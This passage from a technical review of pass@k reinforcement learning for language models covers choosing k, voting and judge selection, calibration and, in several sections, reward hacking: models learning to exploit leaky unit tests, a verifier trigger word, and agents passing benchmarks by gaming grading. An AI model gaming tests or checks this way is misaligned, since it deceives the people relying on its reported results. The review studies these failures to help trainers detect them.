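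| Users take one answer, and ordinary training has stalled with many prompts rarely solved | k = 4 or 8 until pass@k levels off, then k = 1 | Possibly a large gain in pass@1, as with the 7B model on puzzles |
| Users draw several answers and can check them | k equal to the number they draw, but at most n/2 | About 5 to 11 more points of pass@16 for 2 to 4 fewer of pass@1, as in Walder and Karkhanis's runs with k = 8 |
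| Users need both | Two stages, or the per-prompt mixture | Better pass@1, with some of the gain in pass@k lost again on mathematics |
| Only eight rollouts per prompt | k = 2 to 4 | Too much noise if k is close to 8 |
| The model already solves most prompts | k = 1, or milder weights such as MaxRL's | A loss of pass@1 if the trainer uses a large k |

The clearest warning sign is held-out pass@1 falling while pass@k rises. A drop of a few tenths of a point at one checkpoint may be noise, but a steady fall over several checkpoints, as in the five-run experiment, is a reason to lower k or switch to k = 1. Splitting the held-out prompts by how often the starting model solved them also helps. If the loss comes from prompts it solved reliably, interference is the likely cause.

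A trainer can test for interference by calculating the pass@k and pass@1 gradients from the same rollouts on a fixed set of prompts and measuring the cosine similarity between them. If it stays negative, Barakat and colleagues suggest capping the pass@k weights, giving less weight to prompts with negative agreement, or blocking the part of the update that would lower pass@1. They have not tested any of these remedies in full training.

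If neither pass@1 nor pass@k changes, the trainer should check how many prompts have non-zero advantages. If most groups contain some correct answers but few produce an update, k is too close to n. If a reasonable number of groups produce updates but progress is still slow, a higher learning rate may help.

After the switch to k = 1, pass@1 should soon rise. If pass@k falls and pass@1 doesn't rise, the second stage is only narrowing the range of the model's answers, and the last checkpoint before the switch is the better one to keep.

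## Whether more varied answers make a model more reliable in use

A higher pass@k means that the samples more often include a correct answer. Whether the user receives that answer depends on how the system picks one. Suppose a model's success probability p on a prompt is 0.3. Among 64 samples, at least one is almost certain to be correct, yet the chance of delivering a correct answer varies widely:

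| How the system picks | Chance that the delivered answer is right |
|---|---|
| One sample, no check | 30% |
| 64 samples, sound verifier | almost 100% |
| 64 samples, vote, with 70 different wrong answers at 1% each | over 99.9% |
| 64 samples, vote, with one wrong answer at 40% | 17% |
| 64 samples, a random choice among those a language-model judge accepts | 52% |

The values in this table are calculated, not measured. The last row uses error rates from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. One judge cited in the survey accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

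### One answer, or many with a sound verifier

A user who takes one unchecked answer gets pass@1 accuracy, so a gain in pass@k does not help them unless pass@1 rises too. Verma advises developers to report pass@1 when they claim reliability and pass@k when they claim capability.

With a sound verifier, delivered accuracy equals pass@k. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model than any in the experiments on choosing k, on about 12,000 programming-contest problems with k = 8. They tested it on held-out problems from the same collection, CodeContests, and on the hard part of another collection, TACO:

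| Training | CodeContests: pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | TACO hard: pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 11.8 |
| Pass@8 policy gradient | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 | 7.8 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary PPO | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 11.1 |
| PPO with the biased pass@8 advantage | 22.6 | 45.1 | 56.3 | 7.7 | 14.6 | 21.3 |

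On CodeContests, pass@k training adds 7 to 10 points for someone who can test ten programs but subtracts 2 to 6 for someone who takes the first program. On the hard TACO problems, the gain comes with almost no loss in pass@1. The advantage kept growing up to 100 samples, although training used k = 8.

Some users, such as a company whose agent repeats the same task each day, need every attempt to succeed. The usual measure is pass^k, which *WRIT* (2026) describes as the probability that k trials of the same task all succeed. For one prompt with success rate p, this is p^k, so a prompt with p = 0.5 has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%. Raising pass^4 means pushing p towards 1, where the pass@k gradient almost vanishes.

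*Sequent-Prover* (2026) shows how much ordinary narrowing can help such users. It post-trained a 4-billion-parameter model on formal reasoning tasks with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Pass^4 rose from 64.1% to 91.7%, and pass@1 from 85.6% to 97.0%. A user who took one unchecked answer from the trained model therefore did as well as one who could check four answers from the original. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice, so the original model's pass@4 was already high and more varied answers could add little.

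### Choosing by vote

A vote returns the most common final answer among the samples and needs no verifier. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most probable answer. In the third row of the opening table, the correct answer has 30% of the probability and no wrong answer has more than 1%, so the vote returns the correct one. In the fourth row, one wrong answer has 40%, so accuracy falls from 30% with a single sample to about 17% with a vote of 64 and about 3% with a vote of 256.

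Pass@k training with a large k does little to correct this. The correct answer has to become more common than the wrong one, but at p = 0.3 the pass@64 gradient factor k(1 − p)^(k−1) is about 0.00000001. Training for pass@64 therefore barely changes the model, which keeps a nearly perfect pass@64 and a vote that usually fails. With k = 4 the factor is still 1.4, so a trainer who expects users to vote should keep k small even if they will draw many samples.

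Majority voting also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Chen and colleagues found that pass@k training made wrong answers to mazes more varied, which could help the correct answer win a vote. But a model can add many rare wrong answers while its most common wrong answer stays just as frequent, so the number of distinct answers doesn't show whether voting will be more reliable.

A trainer can also reward the model when the vote matches the known answer. Tang and colleagues tried this with their 8B Llama 3 model. On the training problems, it did slightly better than ordinary training for both votes and single answers, with most of the gain coming from harder problems. On the test problems, the unbiased version did slightly worse than ordinary training. The biased version, which also subtracts the group's mean advantage, did slightly better once the model had moved far from its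 starting point. When they trained a 70B model on HARP, a harder collection of problems, the methods performed almost the same.

These results give little reason to prefer the vote objective. It produces an update only from groups in which the leading answer is one vote ahead, which may partly explain the weak results. Tang and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on the nature and size of the dataset.

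#### Using the majority as the answer key

Some training methods that don't use an answer key reward each sample for agreeing with the majority. Unlike the objective above, they never check whether the majority answer is correct, so a model can earn full reward by giving the same answer every time. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. Accuracy rose early in training, then fell sharply as the number of distinct answers shrank, until the model gave the same final answer to whole batches of different problems.

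The method works at the start because the model's mistakes are scattered. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and were still marked wrong. This protection disappears as training makes the samples agree.

Ye and colleagues reduce the problem by rewarding agreement but leaving the final-answer tokens out of the update, so training directly changes only the reasoning tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 29.5% to 43.3% after training. Training on known answers reached 43.9%, and ordinary majority rewards 41.4% at their best checkpoint.

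### Choosing with an imperfect scorer

When nobody has the answer key, a system often asks a second model to judge the candidates. Suppose the judge accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the system delivers one accepted answer at random. If it accepts anything, the chance that the delivered answer is right is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

The formula does not include the number of samples. Drawing more samples makes the judge more likely to accept at least one answer, but it does not make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

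With the judge from the opening table and p = 0.05, the delivered answer is right 12% of the time, although pass@64 is 96%. If the judge accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 33.6%, the delivered answer would be right 82% of the time. Raising p also helps, so pass@k training can still improve the delivered answer on hard prompts, but by much less than pass@k suggests.

Using a judge to grade the candidates creates a further risk, because the system picks the answer with the highest grade. If 1% of answers get top marks by exploiting a flaw in the judge, a set of 64 contains at least one 47% of the time. More varied wrong answers could make the set more likely to contain one.

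Even a strong judge makes many mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, scoring each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of reference models rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the stronger of two judges had newly credited during training.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) combines pass@k advantages with a verifier trained to be strict. The verifier earns 1 for a correct verdict, loses 0.3 for rejecting a right answer and loses 0.8 for accepting a wrong one. It therefore maximizes its expected reward by accepting an answer only if that answer is at least 58% likely to be right. This strictness is sensible when a system has many candidates, because the system can reject one right answer and still choose another if others remain.

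### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Chen and colleagues also tested their puzzle-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks outside the training set, using AIME 2025 and KORBench, which measures reasoning with unfamiliar rules.

| | KORBench, pass@1 | KORBench, pass@k | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5 | 45.9 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Ordinary training | 37.7 | 45.6 | 5.4 | 19.1 |
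| Pass@k training | 47.7 | 63.5 | 7.1 | 22.4 |

The ten-point difference in pass@1 on KORBench is the best evidence that pass@k training can help a user who takes one answer on a new task. Ordinary training barely improved that score. However, KORBench includes ciphers and logic puzzles, and the training puzzles also covered cryptography and logic, so the tasks are more alike than the label "out-of-domain" suggests. On AIME, the advantage of 1.7 points amounts to half a problem. The results come from one model, and Chen and colleagues do not report the spread across runs.

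The paper attributes the transfer to exploration, which it says finds solutions that generalise better. But the model trained with pass@k also scored higher on the puzzles themselves, so it may simply have learned more. Comparing two checkpoints with the same puzzle score, one from each objective, would help show which explanation is right.

Another test of robustness is to reword a problem. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each mathematics problem, drew 16 answers to each, and counted the problems with at least one correct answer to all three. For Qwen3-4B, this share was 26% for the base model, 58% after supervised fine-tuning and 84% at the end of post-training. So ordinary post-training can make solutions less sensitive to wording, even though it often makes them less varied. For one other reinforcement-learning checkpoint, the paper concludes that pass@1 improved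 without this kind of robustness. Running the same test on models trained for pass@k would show whether keeping more solutions improves robustness further.

### When the training verifier accepts wrong answers

On the rarely solved prompts that pass@k training favours, a few wrongly accepted answers can make up all the apparent successes.

The size of the risk can be estimated from the gradient formula, though this is a derivation and not an experimental result. Suppose the model never correctly solves a programming problem, but 2% of its programs pass because the unit tests miss their bug. The verifier's acceptance rate q is then 0.02, and pass@8 is 1 − 0.98⁸ = 15%. The pass@8 gradient factor is 8 × 0.98⁷ = 6.9, compared with 0.0625 for a problem that the model solves half the time. The objective therefore weights the unsolved problem about 110 times as heavily.

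The update itself is not 110 times as large, because the factor multiplies the gradient of q, which tends to be small when q is small. In the toy model with one adjustable parameter per prompt, that gradient is q(1 − q), or 0.0196 for the unsolved problem and 0.25 for the other. The table gives the expected push towards the buggy programs, divided by the push towards correct programs on the half-solved problem:

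| Objective | Relative push towards the buggy programs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.08 |
| GRPO | 0.28 |
| MaxRL, 16 rollouts | 0.5 |
| Pass@8, scaled as in GRPO | 1.5 |
| Pass@8 | 8.7 |

Once half the programs pass with the bug, the pass@8 factor has dropped to 0.0625, and training barely reinforces the bug any further. Ordinary training keeps reinforcing it until almost every program has it. Pass@k training should therefore learn to exploit a flaw in the tests sooner, but exploit it less fully on that problem.

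The derivation also assumes that the verifier accepts the same bug every time. If the verifier instead accepts 2% of wrong answers at random, changing the answers doesn't change q, so the gradient of q is zero and the factor of 6.9 only amplifies noise.

#### Experiments with faulty verifiers

Experiments with single-sample rewards support the distinction between repeatable and random errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can learn to trigger can stall learning or destroy accuracy. In one controlled study they describe, pass@1 was 85.6% after training with a clean verifier and 0.6% after training with one that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

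*Checking the Checkers* also reports a less damaging case, in which leaky tests on MBPP raised the training reward by 8.4 points while held-out accuracy stayed about the same. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, so training does not always learn to exploit a flaw in the tests.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested random verifier errors and found that the highest unit-test reward reached in training was 0.892 when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones. The highest reward was 0.869 when both error rates were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%, where the verdicts carry no information. Each setting had essentially one run. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) explain this tolerance with a model of GRPO in which accuracy improves whenever the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer than a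 wrong one. Their model assumes that right answers sometimes appear among the samples, so it does not apply to prompts the language model never solves.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained one policy against several degraded versions of an exact verifier. One kind of flaw did no harm, while the others led to three different failures, none of which showed up in the degraded verifier's own scores. Pass@k computed with the training verifier would not reveal such failures either.

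#### Protection from other prompts

Training on prompts where the verifier works properly can also make wrong answers less likely. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. They made the verifier accept one chosen wrong answer per problem and varied how many problems shared that answer. Before training, these wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. When each was accepted on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%, because training on the other problems kept penalising it. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. Tripling the learning rate made the share rise by 60 percentage points.

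Pass@k weights could weaken this protection. If the model already succeeds on half its attempts at the problems where the verifier rejects the wrong answer, pass@8 training reduces their push against that answer to one-sixteenth of its strength under ordinary training. It also makes the push from a problem with a 2% acceptance rate about seven times stronger. If the problems where the verifier rejects the wrong answer are also hard, pass@8 strengthens their push too, so the outcome depends on where the verifier makes errors. This prediction is untested because the experiment used ordinary rewards.

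#### How common the errors are

Faulty tests are common enough to make the example realistic. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs, and a repair counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In a recent audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, an attacker with one attempt found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed on 18.4% of sampled tasks. When the attacker could keep revising, this rose to 28.5%. Extra attempts therefore raise the chance of exploiting a faulty test as well as the chance of finding a correct solution. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and MCP Atlas, and found that agents sometimes passed undeservedly, either because they exploited the grading or because the tests were too weak.

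Weak tests also affect the evidence for pass@k training. Walder and Karkhanis measured their programming gains on HumanEval, and according to the survey, expanding its tests eightyfold lowers models' pass@k by up to 19% to 29%. Some of their gains may therefore come from incorrect programs that passed, although they used the same tests for every objective.

This risk is lower in mathematics. At least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, and their main error is rejecting 7% to 14% of correct answers. They still count a correct answer as a success when the model reached it by a lucky guess or faulty reasoning.

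A trainer can look for errors in the tests before training starts. One study in the survey found that checking 16 samples per task predicted where tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst test suites cut the probability that a sample was wrong but still accepted by about half. For pass@k training, the best prompts to check first are those with only one or two successes.

### Harmful answers among the samples

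A reward for the best of k samples does not penalise a harmful answer when another sample is good. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, the chance that 16 samples include at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. A harmful answer may have little effect if a verifier discards it before anyone acts on it, but every sample has consequences if an agent carries out each attempt, perhaps by running commands on a real computer.

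Graded rewards don't automatically fix this. In the earlier example of eight programs scored by their unit tests, max@4 gave the three worst programs the same weight, −0.034. Suppose the worst one deletes the user's files and the trainer lowers its reward from 0 to −100. None of the eight weights changes, because that program was never the best in any group of four. In ordinary training, the −100 would lower the group mean and give the program a large negative advantage. A trainer who uses max@k therefore needs to penalise harmful answers individually, outside the group reward.

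*WebCompass* (2026) had models build web pages, with four attempts per task, and recorded the lowest score. Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 67.0 on a single attempt and 53.6 on the worst of four, while Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 40.0 to 27.8. The study tested finished models and did not compare training objectives. The pass@k experiments described earlier scored whether answers were right, so they don't show whether keeping a model varied makes harmful answers more or less frequent. Existing methods could measure the worst of k before and after such training.

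### Disagreement as a warning

Varied answers can indicate that a model is uncertain. Suppose two models have a pass@1 of 70%. The first always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and that answer is right on 70% of prompts. The second is right 90% of the time on two-thirds of prompts and 30% of the time on the rest, and its wrong answers vary. A system draws eight answers to each prompt and returns one only if at least five match. Otherwise, it refers the prompt to a person.

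The first model's answers to a prompt always agree, so the system delivers an answer on every prompt, and 30% of them are wrong. With the second model, the system delivers an answer on 68% of prompts, and nearly all of those answers are right. Both models have the same single-answer accuracy, but the second is much better for someone who can hand difficult cases to a person.

The benefit depends on the mistakes being scattered. If the second model's mistakes on a hard prompt were mostly the same wrong answer, its samples would often agree on that answer. Using different models does not necessarily solve this, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, are equivalent to only about two independent votes.

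The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) instead proposes rewarding agreement among a model's responses. Consistent answers are valuable when people ask the same question in different words. But training for agreement without checking correctness removes disagreement as a warning of possible errors, and the collapse under majority rewards is an extreme example.

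The same concern applies to the confidence a model reports. A model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) observes that rewarding correctness alone does not produce calibration, and that systems which filter answers by confidence let confident mistakes through. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds severe overconfidence after RLVR. It explains this partly with a proof that the best policy puts all its probability on one correct answer. This is too strong when a prompt has several correct answers, because any mixture of them earns the same reward, but training often produces a concentrated policy anyway.

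If concentration causes overconfidence, preserving variety might reduce it. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests an entropy bonus for this purpose. The closest experimental support comes from Jin and colleagues, who found that a small bonus kept a wider gap between the model's confidence in right and wrong answers. There appears to be no published calibration test of a model trained for pass@k. A higher pass@k would not guarantee good calibration, because pass@k depends only on how often the model is right, not on how confident it is when it is wrong.
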